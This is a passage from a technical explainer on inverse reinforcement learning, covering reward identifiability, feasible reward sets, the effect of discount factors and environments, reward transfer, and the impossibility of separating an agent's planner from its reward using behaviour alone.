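| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Random choice at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The gains in prediction over the other fitted models are statistically significant but small. A model can predict routes well even if its weights differ from the drivers' own.

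### Bayesian inference

The third model in the table comes from the Bayesian approach, which Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007. The observer starts with a prior, a probability for each reward before seeing any behaviour, and multiplies it by the probability of the observed actions:

P(r | data) ∝ P(r)·Π exp(Q*(s, a)/β) / Σ exp(Q*(s, b)/β)

The product is over the observed state-action pairs, and the sum is over all actions b available in that state. Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a and acting optimally afterwards, and β sets how random the agent is. The result is a distribution over rewards, which the observer can average or use to measure how uncertain each weight is.

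The zero reward remains possible but becomes improbable. On the two-cell track with β = 1, ten choices of "right" in a row are about 220 times as likely under the reward (-1, 1) as under zero.

Ziebart and colleagues object to the action model because it can give equally good routes different probabilities. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two of them share their first road. Under the action model, a driver chooses at random at each junction, and so takes the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. Their own model gives each route a probability of one third.

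Choosing the prior is the harder problem. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, prove that treating all rewards between -1 and 1 as equally likely, the obvious choice for an observer who knows nothing, can favour some policies over others. In the two-cell track with rewards attached only to states, if the agent is optimal, this prior gives a probability of one half to "always right" and one half to "always left". It rules out shuttling before the observer sees any behaviour, because shuttling is optimal only if the two cells' rewards are exactly equal, which has probability zero.

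### What researchers use now

Of the three rules, maximum entropy has had the most influence. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) calls the causal version of this rule the most popular formulation of the inverse problem. The original version handles random dynamics only approximately. The causal version lets each action depend only on what has already happened, and leads to the entropy-regularised policies whose exact formulas are in the next section.

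Later methods kept the principle and replaced the hand-picked features. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) traces these methods from feature matching to Guided Cost Learning, which fits a neural network as the cost, and to GAIL, which trains a policy to visit the same states and actions as the demonstrator. Among modern methods, Kang's lecture note covers GAIL, IQ-Learn, maximum-likelihood estimation from fixed data, and a related adversarial method that, unlike GAIL, returns a reward.

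These methods handle problems far too large for a linear program, but they don't remove the ambiguity. In transport research, where maximum entropy is well established, Tran, Bui and Mai conclude in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) that the learned reward is generally not unique. A reward that reproduces today's routes may not predict what drivers will do when a road closes or a toll is introduced, and Tran et al. found little evidence from actual interventions of this kind.

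### Keeping the whole set

An observer can also decline to choose and report every reward that fits. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this feasible reward set for tasks that last H steps, with rewards between -1 and 1 that may depend on the state, the action and the step h. Every reward in the set has the form

r_h(s, a) = V_h(s) - Σ P_h(s′ | s, a)·V_{h+1}(s′) - A_h(s, a)

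Here V can be any function that is zero after the last step. A is what the agent would lose by taking the action. It is never negative, and it is zero for the actions the agent takes. The two terms with V are potential shaping, the counterpart of the cart's free weight c. They add up to an amount fixed by the starting state. If A is zero everywhere, all behaviour is equally good, so each V gives a reward equivalent to the zero reward.

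To write down this set, the observer needs the transition probabilities and a list of the actions the agent takes. How often the agent takes each action doesn't matter, because an optimal agent takes only actions that are among the best. When the observer has to estimate the transition probabilities, the estimated set differs from the true one. Metelli and colleagues measure the difference by the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from a reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other.

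In their setting the observer can try any action in any state at any step and see what follows. With S states and A actions, getting the distance below ε with probability 1 - δ takes a number of trials of the order of

(H³·S·A/ε²)·(log(1/δ) + S)

They prove that in the worst case no method can succeed with fewer trials, and that trying every action in every state equally often comes within logarithmic factors of this minimum. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of trials, and doubling the length of the task multiplies it by eight (by four if the dynamics are the same at every step). The bound holds even if the observer already knows the policy, so all these trials are needed to learn the environment.

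Restricting the set to simpler rewards can make it harder to estimate. Suppose one action leads to place X slightly more than half the time and otherwise to place Y, while the alternative leads to each exactly half the time. The agent takes the first action. If rewards depend only on states, the observer concludes that the agent likes X at least as much as Y. But if the observer estimates the first action's probability of reaching X as slightly below one half, they conclude that the agent likes Y at least as much as X. The estimated set is then far from the true one, however small the error. This can't happen if rewards can also depend on actions, because the agent might like the first action itself. Requiring a minimum margin is risky for the same reason. In another example, a small error in the dynamics leaves no reward that meets the requirement.

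### When a set is enough

Whether the observer needs to identify a single reward depends on what the reward will be used for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares how much ambiguity about the reward a data source leaves with how much a task can tolerate. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that, for computing an optimal policy, any reward with the same optimal policies as the true one is enough. The zero reward belongs to the feasible set but fails this test because it makes every policy optimal.

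On the three-cell track, every feasible reward ranks cell 3 at least as high as the other cells. The feasible set is therefore as good as the true reward for predicting that the agent would settle in cell 3 if it could go anywhere. But if cell 3 closes, the set can't tell us whether the agent would prefer cell 1 or cell 2, because the feasible rewards rank cells 1 and 2 differently. Picking a single reward from the set would give an answer, but the selection rule would determine it.

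Sometimes the observer must act without knowing which feasible reward is the right one. Lazzati and Metelli sort the existing methods into three groups. These include methods that choose an arbitrary feasible reward, which may be wrong, and methods that guard against the worst case. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) takes the worst-case approach, maximising performance under the least favourable reward in the set. With rewards between 0 and 1, sending the agent to cell 2 loses at most 0.9 per step compared with cell 1, while sending it to cell 1 loses at most 1 compared with cell 2. The cautious choice is therefore cell 2, but the margin depends more on the discount factor and the reward bounds than on anything the agent has shown about the two cells.

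The third group averages over the set. Because the total reward of a policy is linear in r, the policy that is optimal for the average reward has the smallest average loss. Lazzati and Metelli replace the biased prior with one that gives every deterministic policy the same weight in the environment where the observer watched the agent, and derive a formula for the average reward. If the agent follows an optimal deterministic policy, the rescaled average reward in each state it visited is 1 for the observed action and 0 for any other action.

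Like the cost (u + Kx)², this reward favours following the observed policy. In simulations on a ten-by-ten grid, Lazzati and Metelli reversed the direction in which each action moves the agent. An agent following the policy computed from the average reward tries to repeat the demonstrated actions in the same cells, although these now move it the opposite way. This is right only if the observed agent cared about the actions themselves rather than where they led, and the demonstrations fit both explanations.

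### Letting the observer choose the environments

Amin and Singh propose collecting better data instead, by observing the agent in different environments. For example, a psychologist studying a mouse can rebuild the maze, and each new maze adds inequalities that the same reward must satisfy. They prove that, unless the true reward is constant, an observer who can set the transition probabilities freely can find the reward of every state to within ε, on the scale from 0 to 1. The number of experiments needed grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states.

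The observer first finds the agent's best and worst states. To find the best, it pairs up the states and gives the agent two actions, one that stays and one that switches to the partner. The agent ends up in the state it prefers in each pair, so every experiment halves the list of candidates. The same method finds the worst state. The observer then makes the best and worst states impossible to leave. In every other state, the agent can stay for good or accept a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 - α. If it stays, its reward there is at least 1 - α. The observer adjusts α and repeats the experiment, each time halving the uncertainty about the reward in all these states at once.

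In cell 1, the three-cell agent with reward (0.8, 0, 1) turns down gambles with α = 0.5 and α = 0.25 but accepts one with α = 0.125. Its reward for cell 1 is therefore between 0.75 and 0.875, and the observer knows that it prefers cell 1 to cell 2. About 27 experiments are enough for a thousand states and an accuracy of 0.01.

The proof assumes that the agent understands each new environment and acts optimally in it, that the observer sees the complete policy, and that the reward depends only on the state. If the agent disliked risk itself, apart from the outcomes, the observer would infer the wrong reward.

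Few observers have such control, so Amin and Singh also consider a fixed set of environments. Their greedy rule picks the environment that removes the largest volume of feasible rewards in the worst case, over everything the agent might do there. They prove that this rule removes almost as much volume as the best plan of n experiments can guarantee, provided the observer can run a logarithmic factor more than n experiments.

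They tested this idea on ten-by-ten mazes in which the observer could only place walls. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. With a single maze and the margin rule, the best of 1,300 combinations of maze and settings still misjudged some cell's reward by more than 5. The agent takes the shortest path to the big reward, and on most routes its behaviour doesn't reveal that it also values the small ones. Walls can reveal this by making the big reward much farther away than a small one. With the discount factor of 0.8 used in this test, the agent settles for a small reward when the big one is at least eleven steps farther away. When the agent is a person, however, every new maze requires another demonstration, a difficulty that *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) stresses in comparing this problem with the design of training environments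 for machines.

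## Recovering the reward from a noisy policy, and what a second environment adds

An agent that always takes its best action, like the one on the two-cell track, reveals only which action is better. An agent that makes mistakes reveals more if it takes slightly worse actions often and much worse ones rarely, because the frequencies then measure how much worse each action is. The observer again has equations, like the ones for the cart, instead of inequalities.

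### From frequencies to rewards

To use the frequencies, the observer needs a rule that connects them to the objective. The usual choice is the entropy-regularised policy, the behaviour model of causal maximum entropy. The agent maximises its discounted rewards plus, at every step, β times the entropy of its choice. β is the temperature, and a higher temperature makes the agent more random. Q(s, a) is again the value of taking action a and then behaving optimally:

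Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ·Σ P(s′ | s, a)·V(s′)

The best policy is then

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) - V(s))/β), with V(s) = β·log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/β)

where the second sum runs over the actions. V is a softened maximum of the Q values, and it includes the future bonuses for randomness.

For two actions a and b in the same state, V(s) cancels, and the difference Q(s, a) - Q(s, b) equals β times the logarithm of π(a | s)/π(b | s). If the agent picks a four times as often as b, a is better by 1.39·β. If it picks a 99 times as often, a is better by 4.6·β. But Q combines the reward for this step with the value of everything that follows, and the observer wants the reward alone. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, take the logarithm of the policy and substitute the definition of Q:

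r(s, a) = β·log π(a | s) + V(s) - γ·Σ P(s′ | s, a)·V(s′)

The observer knows everything on the right except V, which can be any function of the state. If we choose any V and define r by the formula, then exp(Q(s, a)/β) equals π(a | s)·exp(V(s)/β). The probabilities add up to 1, so summing over the actions gives exp(V(s)/β), and the chosen V satisfies the equation for the value function. That equation has only one solution because γ is below 1, so an agent with this reward has this V and behaves exactly as observed.

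The scale is still a convention, and the observer can measure rewards only in units of the temperature. From here on β = 1.

### The agent that stays or switches

Suppose an agent moves between two places, A and B, by pressing one of two buttons, "stay" and "switch", which always work. The discount factor is 0.9. From a long recording, an observer learns that the agent presses "stay" with probability 0.8 in A and 0.5 in B. If V = 0 in both places, the rewards are the logarithms of the button probabilities. If V(A) = 1 and V(B) = 0, the formula adds 1 - 0.9 = 0.1 to the reward for staying in A and 1 to the reward for switching from A, leaves the reward for staying in B unchanged, and subtracts 0.9 from the reward for switching from B.

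| | V = (0, 0) | V = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | -0.223 | -0.123 |
| Switch from A | -1.609 | -0.609 |
| Stay in B | -0.693 | -0.693 |
| Switch from B | -0.693 | -1.593 |

In the first column, an agent in B has no reason to prefer either button. In the second, it would rather be in A but dislikes pressing "switch" in B, and the two cancel exactly. So both agents press "stay" in B half the time.

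The difference between the columns is potential shaping. Along any path the added terms are V(s0) - γ·V(s1), then γ·V(s1) - γ²·V(s2), and so on. All but V(s0) cancel, and the agent can't influence V(s0). Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that shaping never changes which policies are optimal. For an optimal agent, the feasible set also contained an unknown loss for each action the agent never takes. A noisy agent's action frequencies determine those losses, so only shaping remains. Counting gives the same answer. With two places and two buttons there are four rewards, but the policy gives only two independent numbers, one per place. The two missing numbers are V(A) and V(B), and in general one number per state is missing.

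The choice of V does not affect how much better one policy is than another in the same environment. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, point out that the log-probabilities can stand in for the reward in such comparisons. For example, starting in A, always staying earns 9.52 more than always switching under the rewards in either column. V adds V(A) to both policies' totals, and that term cancels when one total is subtracted from the other.

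Answering questions about the reward itself requires another assumption. Economists often fix the reward of one reference action in every state, for example by setting the payoff of an outside option to zero. Van der Laan and colleagues generalise this to fixing the average reward in each state under any chosen reference policy, and they recover the rest by solving a Bellman equation. Different choices of reference can give very different rewards that all fit the film exactly. If the observer assumes that "stay" is worth zero, switching earns -5.62 in A and 4.23 in B, so the agent seems eager to get to A. If the observer assumes that "switch" is worth zero, staying earns 0.95 in A and 0.43 in B, so the agent seems to like keeping still in both states, a little more in A.

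The assumption that the reward depends only on the place is different, because the film can show it to be false. An agent that stays in A four times out of five because A is a better place should also leave B four times out of five. This agent leaves B only half the time, so no such reward explains its behaviour. Cao and colleagues give the general test, a set of linear equations for V that must have a solution. They also show that the solution is unique up to a constant exactly when no function of the state, other than a constant, has the same expected value at the next step whichever action the agent takes.

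### A second discount factor

Now suppose the observer also films the agent with the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.5. An experimenter can arrange something like this by ending the session at random after half of the steps, since an agent that may not reach the next step has less reason to care about it. (This works exactly only if the agent doesn't discount for reasons of its own.)

If the first column holds the true rewards, the agent still presses "stay" with probability 0.8 in A and 0.5 in B, because V is zero at every discount factor when the reward is the logarithm of the policy. If the second column holds the true rewards, the agent cares less about reaching A, and the probabilities become 0.713 in A and 0.617 in B.

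The observer can also work backwards from these numbers without having a list of candidates. Let D be V(A) - V(B) at the first discount factor and D′ the same difference at the second. The formula must give the same rewards from both films. For the reward of staying in A minus that of staying in B, this means

0.470 + 0.1·D = 0.145 + 0.5·D′

and for the reward of staying in A minus that of switching from A,

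1.386 - 0.9·D = 0.911 - 0.5·D′

Adding the two equations eliminates D′ and leaves 1.856 - 0.8·D = 1.056, so D = 1, which selects the second column. Only a constant added to all four rewards remains undetermined.

The two films also let us check the assumptions. If a single reward explains both, the log odds of staying must fall in A by as much as they rise in B. Here they fall from 1.386 to 0.911 in A and rise from 0 to 0.475 in B, a change of 0.475 in each.

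The second discount factor should be well away from the first, because solving for D means dividing by the difference between them, which is 0.4 here. If the logarithms from the second film are each off by 0.01, D is off by at most 0.025. With a second factor of 0.89, the same errors could shift D by 1, which is the whole difference between the two columns.

Cao and colleagues ran the same comparison on a randomly generated problem with 10 states and 5 actions. A reward fitted to the policy for a discount factor of 0.95 reproduced that policy almost perfectly but differed from the true reward, even though the observer knew the policy and dynamics exactly. When they added the policy for a discount factor of 0.25, the fit recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller.

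### When two environments are enough

Different dynamics can do the same job as a different discount factor. Suppose the observer has a reward that explains both films and wants to know whether another would do as well. Any alternative must differ from it by a shaping term in the first environment, and by a shaping term in the second:

w(s) - γ·Σ P(s′ | s, a)·w(s′) = w̃(s) - γ̃·Σ P̃(s′ | s, a)·w̃(s′) for all s and a

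The symbols with a tilde belong to the second environment. Cao and colleagues call the two environments value-distinguishing if this equation forces w or w̃ to be constant, and they prove that the reward is then unique up to a constant. With n states and k actions there are n·k equations for 2n unknowns, so two environments are usually enough if the actions' effects are sufficiently varied. Amin and Singh, whose agent made no mistakes, had to choose their environments much more carefully.

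Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test that a computer can run. For each action a, they place I - γP_a beside I - γ̃P̃_a, where P_a is the matrix of transition probabilities for that action, and then stack the results for all the actions. The reward is unique up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2n - 1, which is one less than its number of columns because the constant cannot be determined.

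If only the discount factor differs, the test is simpler. Subtracting each other action's transition matrix from the first action's and stacking the differences must give a matrix of rank n - 1. The agent with two buttons has one difference, [1 -1; -1 1], which has rank 1 as required, so any two different discount factors would have worked. The same condition makes a reward that depends only on the state unique from a single film, provided such a reward exists.

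The test always fails if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. The agent's choices don't reveal how much it cares about that part, as with the second cart that nobody could push. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments then makes the reward identifiable. They call these variables exogenous and note that they are common in economics. In one of their examples, a firm decides how much to invest while its productivity drifts at random. With 400 states, two environments gave a rank of 552 instead of the required 799.

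Knowing the form of the reward can make up for this. In the investment model, the firm's reward is a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment. If the observer assumes this form, only the three weights are unknown, and the two environments determine them exactly. Even the constant is determined, because no combination of the three features is the same in every state.

An observer who has only estimates of the transition probabilities can't rely on the matrix's rank, because small random errors can make a rank-deficient matrix appear to have the required rank. Rolland and colleagues instead use the second-smallest singular value, which measures how far the matrix is from losing another rank. If each estimated transition matrix is off by at most ε, the true matrix has the required rank when this value exceeds ε·√(2k) times the larger discount factor, where k is the number of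 actions. With five actions and a discount factor of 0.9, that threshold is about 2.8·ε.

### One environment with a deadline

A deadline can replace the second environment, as it did for the cart. Suppose the agent with two buttons has the rewards in the second column, knows when the session ends, and gets nothing afterwards. At the last step only the immediate rewards count, and it presses "stay" with probability 0.62 in A and 0.71 in B. One step earlier the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.57, and long before the end they are 0.8 and 0.5. The last choice shows how the two buttons' immediate rewards compare within each place. The choice before it also depends on the value of being in A rather than B for one more step, so it provides the missing comparison between the places.

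Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when an observer can recover the reward from a noisy policy, given deterministic dynamics, one known starting state and a reward that doesn't change over time. Under the maximum entropy model, the probability of a path is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so the observer can compare the total rewards of any two paths. To get from totals to the rewards of single steps, the observer needs paths that combine the steps in enough different ways.

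That can fail on a chessboard where every move takes the agent from a white square to a black one or back. Suppose the reward rises by c on every white square and falls by c/γ on every black one. Each change on white cancels the discounted change on the black square that follows. Any remainder depends only on the starting colour and the number of steps, so all the paths still compare as before.

Kim and colleagues prove that a rhythm of this kind is the only obstacle if the agent can get from every combination of state and action to every other. For a long enough horizon, the reward is then identifiable up to a constant if and only if no whole number above 1 divides the length of every cycle. A single place where the agent can stand still is enough to meet this condition, because it creates a cycle of length 1. They therefore advise a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse likes to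 build a maze in which the mouse can stay put. This works only if the mouse knows when the session will end, because the information comes from how its behaviour changes as the deadline approaches.

The path argument fails when the dynamics are random. If every action leads to every state with equal probability, an agent that prefers one state acts at random, just like an agent with no preference. Cao and colleagues extend the result to random dynamics in which each state offers at least as many independent actions as there are possible next states, and to any known final reward.

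Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning True Objectives*, give a test that needs no such condition. The unknowns are the reward and a value function for each time step, and the log-probabilities at every step are linear in them. The observer finds every change to the unknowns that leaves the log-probabilities the same. If these changes alter the reward only by a constant, the reward is identifiable. The test takes time polynomial in the size of the problem. The paper also defines weaker goals, which require only the total reward of each path, up to a constant that is either the same for all starting states or different for each. These are harder to check because the number of paths usually grows exponentially with the horizon.

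Shehab and colleagues applied the test to a five-by-five grid with 15 steps, where a move goes astray one time in ten. The open grid passed. It failed when they removed the option of staying in the same cell, because the agent then alternated again between black and white cells, as on a chessboard. It also failed when the agent started inside a strip that it could leave but never re-enter, and when a wall forced it to climb the whole left-hand column before it could choose where to go. In both of these cases, the observer could change the rewards in those cells without affecting the policy. Shehab and colleagues then assumed that the agent cares only about its distance from a burger joint and from a charging station. This made the reward identifiable in the walled grid for every placement of the joint and station they tried. In three of the four placements they show, the constant could be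 determined too.

### How much film it takes

All these tests assume that the observer knows the policy exactly. In practice the observer has to estimate it by counting actions, and the most informative actions are often the rarest. After 1,000 visits to a state, the standard error of the logarithm of a probability of 0.2 is about 0.06. For a probability of 0.001, or about one button press in the whole film, it is about 1. If the agent never takes an action in the recorded visits, the estimated reward for that action is minus infinity.

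If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the observer can pool evidence from all the states. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a version of maximum entropy that chooses the weights under which the recorded behaviour comes closest to optimal. They prove that, with n recorded trajectories, the squared error of the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The divergence between the agent's trajectories and those of the recovered policy shrinks at the same rate, except for any part caused by the features being unable to express the agent's reward. Earlier bounds on this divergence shrank only as 1/√n, so halving them took four times as many trajectories instead of twice as many. When the dynamics are deterministic and the features can express the agent's reward, no method can improve on the rate for the weights by more than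 logarithmic factors.

They measure error in the weights by its effect on behaviour, so errors in directions that hardly change the policy count for little, and errors in shaping directions don't count at all. The fast rate therefore doesn't help determine V. It also isn't a general advantage over copying, because behaviour cloning achieves the same rate when a simple formula with equally many features describes the policy. Inferring a reward saves data mainly when a simple reward produces a complex policy.

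In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) study a harder case, where the data are one long recording in which each moment depends on the one before, and the policies can be as flexible as neural networks. They use least squares to select one of the compatible rewards, and bound the distance between their estimate and this reward. They state that the selected reward only represents the class of compatible rewards, so it may not be the agent's own.

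Van der Laan and colleagues provide confidence intervals for comparisons between policies, such as the 9.52 above, and for the value that the agent would get if some of its actions disappeared and it adapted to the remaining ones. A flexible model of the policy has to smooth the data, which introduces errors that an ordinary interval does not account for. Van der Laan and colleagues calculate how a small error in the estimated policy or dynamics would change the final answer, and add a correction that cancels this effect to first order. The intervals then shrink at the usual rate of 1/√n, provided the fitted models are accurate enough and the agent takes every action with a probability well above zero. The method takes the discount factor as known.

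### Taking the reward somewhere else

So far most of the questions have been about behaviour at home, in the environment where the observer made the film. Suppose now that someone crosses the wires, so that the "stay" button moves the agent and the "switch" button keeps it where it is. The agent knows this. Here is how often it should press "stay" under four of the rewards that fit the original film perfectly, if those rewards belong to the buttons:

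| Reward | Pressing "stay" in A | Pressing "stay" in B |
|---|---|---|
| V = (0, 0) | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| V = (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| "Stay" is worth zero | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| "Switch" is worth zero | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Under the first reward, the agent would press the same buttons as before in any environment, because V is zero everywhere and it makes no difference where a button leads. An observer who uses the log-probabilities as the reward has only restated the policy, as with the cost (u + Kx)² for the cart. Under the second reward, the agent always wanted to get from B to A but disliked the "switch" button. In the new environment the other button takes it there, so it presses that button four times out of five.

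The predictions diverge because the shaping term depends on the dynamics. In B, the second reward subtracts 0.9 for pressing "switch", which is the discounted value of A. In the original environment, the button led to A, and the benefit of arriving there cancelled this penalty. After the rewiring, the button no longer leads to A, but the penalty remains. The leaking track separated the cart's equivalent cost functions in the same way, and changing the discount factor also breaks the cancellation.

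If the observer had attached the charge to the journey from B to A, whichever button starts it, the charge would have stayed with that journey when the dynamics changed. Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem covers this kind of shaping and holds for any dynamics with the same discount factor. If every reward were attached to a journey, the four rows would all show the agent swapping buttons. But the film fits a charge on the button as well as a charge on the journey, just as the demonstrations fit both readings on Lazzati and Metelli's grid with reversed moves.

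Filming the agent after the rewiring would resolve the ambiguity, because this environment and the original one together pass the rank test. Rolland and colleagues prove more generally that every reward that fits the environments already filmed predicts the right policy in a new one if and only if filming the agent there wouldn't narrow down the rewards any further. The observer can check this condition in advance by comparing the ranks of two matrices, and it can hold even when the reward isn't identifiable. In a windy grid with 400 states, the reward stayed ambiguous however many environments they added, because the wind was exogenous. But after four environments with different winds, adding more didn't reduce the ambiguity any further, and the recovered reward gave the right policy for a new wind distribution.

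Even when the observer has fixed a single reward by assumption, errors in estimating it carry over to the new environment. Suppose the observer estimates the reward in the original environment, then treats that estimate as exact when solving the new problem. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that any error left in the original environment's equations then affects the values computed for the new one in direct proportion. They solve the equations for both environments together, which removes this effect to first order, although errors from estimating the dynamics remain. A test on a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with the theory.

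Their guarantees hold for the reward that the chosen normalisation defines. The last two rows of the table show the results for the rewired buttons under two common normalisations, setting "stay" to zero and setting "switch" to zero. One row predicts that the agent almost never presses "stay" in B, and the other that it presses it two times out of three, however much film of the original environment the observer has.

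## When the observer does not know how the agent turns goals into actions

Every estimate so far has assumed a model of how the agent chooses actions. The cart's pusher minimises a cost exactly, and the agent with two buttons chooses better actions exponentially more often. People do neither reliably. They forget things, plan only a few steps ahead and put off what they meant to do. An observer who doesn't know how an agent turns goals into actions has to infer both the goals and that process from the same observations.

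### One behaviour, opposite goals

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) divides the agent into a reward R, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner p, which maps a reward to a policy. The planner therefore contains all of the agent's rationality, mistakes and biases. The observer sees the policy π and looks for pairs (p, R) with p(R) = π.

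Take the agent on the two-cell track that always moves right. At least three pairs explain it:

- The planner picks the policy with the highest total reward, and the right-hand cell has a reward of 1.
- The planner picks the policy with the lowest total reward, and the right-hand cell has a reward of -1.
- The planner always moves right, whatever the reward, and the reward is zero everywhere.

So the agent may want to reach the right-hand cell, want to avoid it, or be indifferent to it. Every reward function fits the observed behaviour, because the agent may have a planner that always moves right, whatever the reward.

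The comments on *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (Armstrong, 2016) contain more familiar examples. One commenter points out that people may like apples, or may dislike them and irrationally act as if they liked them. Armstrong describes someone who says they are perfectly happy while a gun is pointed at them. An observer with a sensible model of people concludes that this person is lying, while an observer who assumes everyone is rational concludes that the person enjoys the threat.

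This is a serious problem for a machine that is supposed to serve the agent. Mindermann and Armstrong use a result that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. If every reward is still possible, then for any policy the machine follows, there is a reward under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss. On the two-cell track, with rewards between -1 and 1 and no discounting, staying in the wrong cell loses up to 2 per step. A machine that divides its time equally between the cells loses at most 1 per step, and no other plan guarantees a smaller loss.

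### Why more environments do not settle it

Equivalent costs also produce identical behaviour, but a new environment can separate them, as the leaking track did for the cart and a second discount factor did for the agent with two buttons. No environment separates a maximiser from a minimiser with the opposite reward, because the policy with the highest total of R is always the policy with the lowest total of -R. Amin and Singh's observer offered gambles to the three-cell agent with rewards (0.8, 0, 1), and a minimiser with rewards (-0.8, 0, -1) would have accepted and refused the same ones. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore give their observer the complete policy from the start, so it can predict every action and learns nothing more by watching longer.

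Noisy choices don't help the observer either, because the formula for an entropy-regularised policy, exp((Q - V)/β), gives the same probabilities if Q, V and the temperature β all change sign. We could treat the temperature as a unit of measurement only because we assumed it was positive.

Some of the false explanations are easier to rule out. Mindermann and Armstrong also consider a greedy planner, which looks only at the immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. This reward is the counterpart of the cost (u + Kx)² for the cart. If the observer crosses the wires of the two buttons and the agent swaps buttons in response, a greedy planner cannot explain both films with any fixed reward for pressing buttons. The minimiser still can, as can the planner that ignores its reward if its habits may depend on the wiring.

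### Does a preference for simple explanations help?

Any set of measurements fits many laws of nature, and scientists prefer the simple ones. One might hope to dismiss the agent that hates the right-hand cell in the same way. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. Their argument has four steps:

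1. Anyone who has a pair (p, R) that explains the behaviour can compute the policy by applying p to R. This takes only a short program, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy.
2. Another short program turns the policy into one of the odd pairs, such as a planner that always returns this policy and a reward of zero. The odd pairs are therefore among the simplest explanations.
3. A third short program puts a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward. The opposite of the true pair is therefore about as simple as the true pair.
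4. A pair that people would find reasonable is much more complex than the policy, so a preference for simplicity counts against it.

They prove the first three steps on an assumption about the programming language, and only conjecture the fourth.

The assumption is necessary because complexity depends on the language. Mindermann and Armstrong concede that their theorem is false in some languages, such as one that abbreviates the true pair to a single symbol. They call a language reasonable if the short programs in the argument add at most c bits, for some c that seems intuitively small. This definition is vague, but that doesn't help the observer identify the true pair. In ordinary languages, finding a maximum takes a short loop and changing a sign takes one character. To choose a language that makes the true pair short, the observer would have to know it already.

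A more serious weakness is that the proof leaves out differences of up to c bits, which matter under a prior that favours simplicity. Such a prior typically halves the probability for every extra bit, so with c = 10 the odds of the true pair against its opposite can lie anywhere between 1,024 to 1 and 1 to 1,024. The prior may therefore strongly favour one pair, but the argument doesn't show that it would be the true one. Observing behaviour can't change these odds, because both pairs predict the same actions.

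Mindermann and Armstrong support the fourth step by arguing that a reasonable pair has to contain a lot of information. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full account of the planner has to give the size of this effect for each person and product, and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that subjects differed over which answer to a puzzle about risky choices was rational, and some changed their minds when they heard an argument for the other side. Thousands of years of thought about rationality have also produced no simple method for inferring goals from behaviour, which Mindermann and Armstrong regard as indicative but not proof.

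The conjecture could still be wrong, because the shortest description of a policy may itself involve a goal. A table of a chess program's moves in every position would be vastly longer than the program, which consists of a search procedure and a value for checkmate. Here the sensible pair is about as simple as the policy. The odd pairs are only slightly more complex, since "run this program and reward whatever it does" adds about a line. Simplicity therefore slightly favours the sensible pair over the odd ones, but it still doesn't reliably favour it over a program that searches for the worst outcome and assigns checkmate a value of -1.

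### Assumptions from outside the film

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that the observer needs assumptions about the planner or the reward that no observation of behaviour can supply. They call these normative assumptions. People constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share such assumptions. The hope is that a few of them are enough to infer the rest from data.

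One theory is that people make the best use of limited computing power. If so, many biases might be efficient shortcuts in the environment in which humans evolved, which would narrow down the planner. Mindermann and Armstrong think using the theory this way would be extremely hard in practice. It would also require human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's, which they reject.

The observer can also study the agent's mistakes in tasks where the goal is already known. For example, the observer could pay the agent on the track for every step it spends in the right-hand cell. If the agent goes there, the observer concludes that it is a maximiser and interprets its behaviour in other tasks on that assumption. This works only if the agent plans the same way in both kinds of task and wants the money, since a minimiser that hates money would go to the same cell. In 2019, Shah and colleagues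 tried learning the behaviour model and the reward in separate steps, but they ran into significant practical difficulties, according to Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

If no task with a known goal is available, the observer can start from a noisily rational planner with many adjustable parameters and let it adapt to the agent's systematic mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong call an early attempt of this kind promising. The observer must assume that the true planner is close to the starting point, which rules out a planner that minimises reward.

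### Putting a limit on the agent's mistakes

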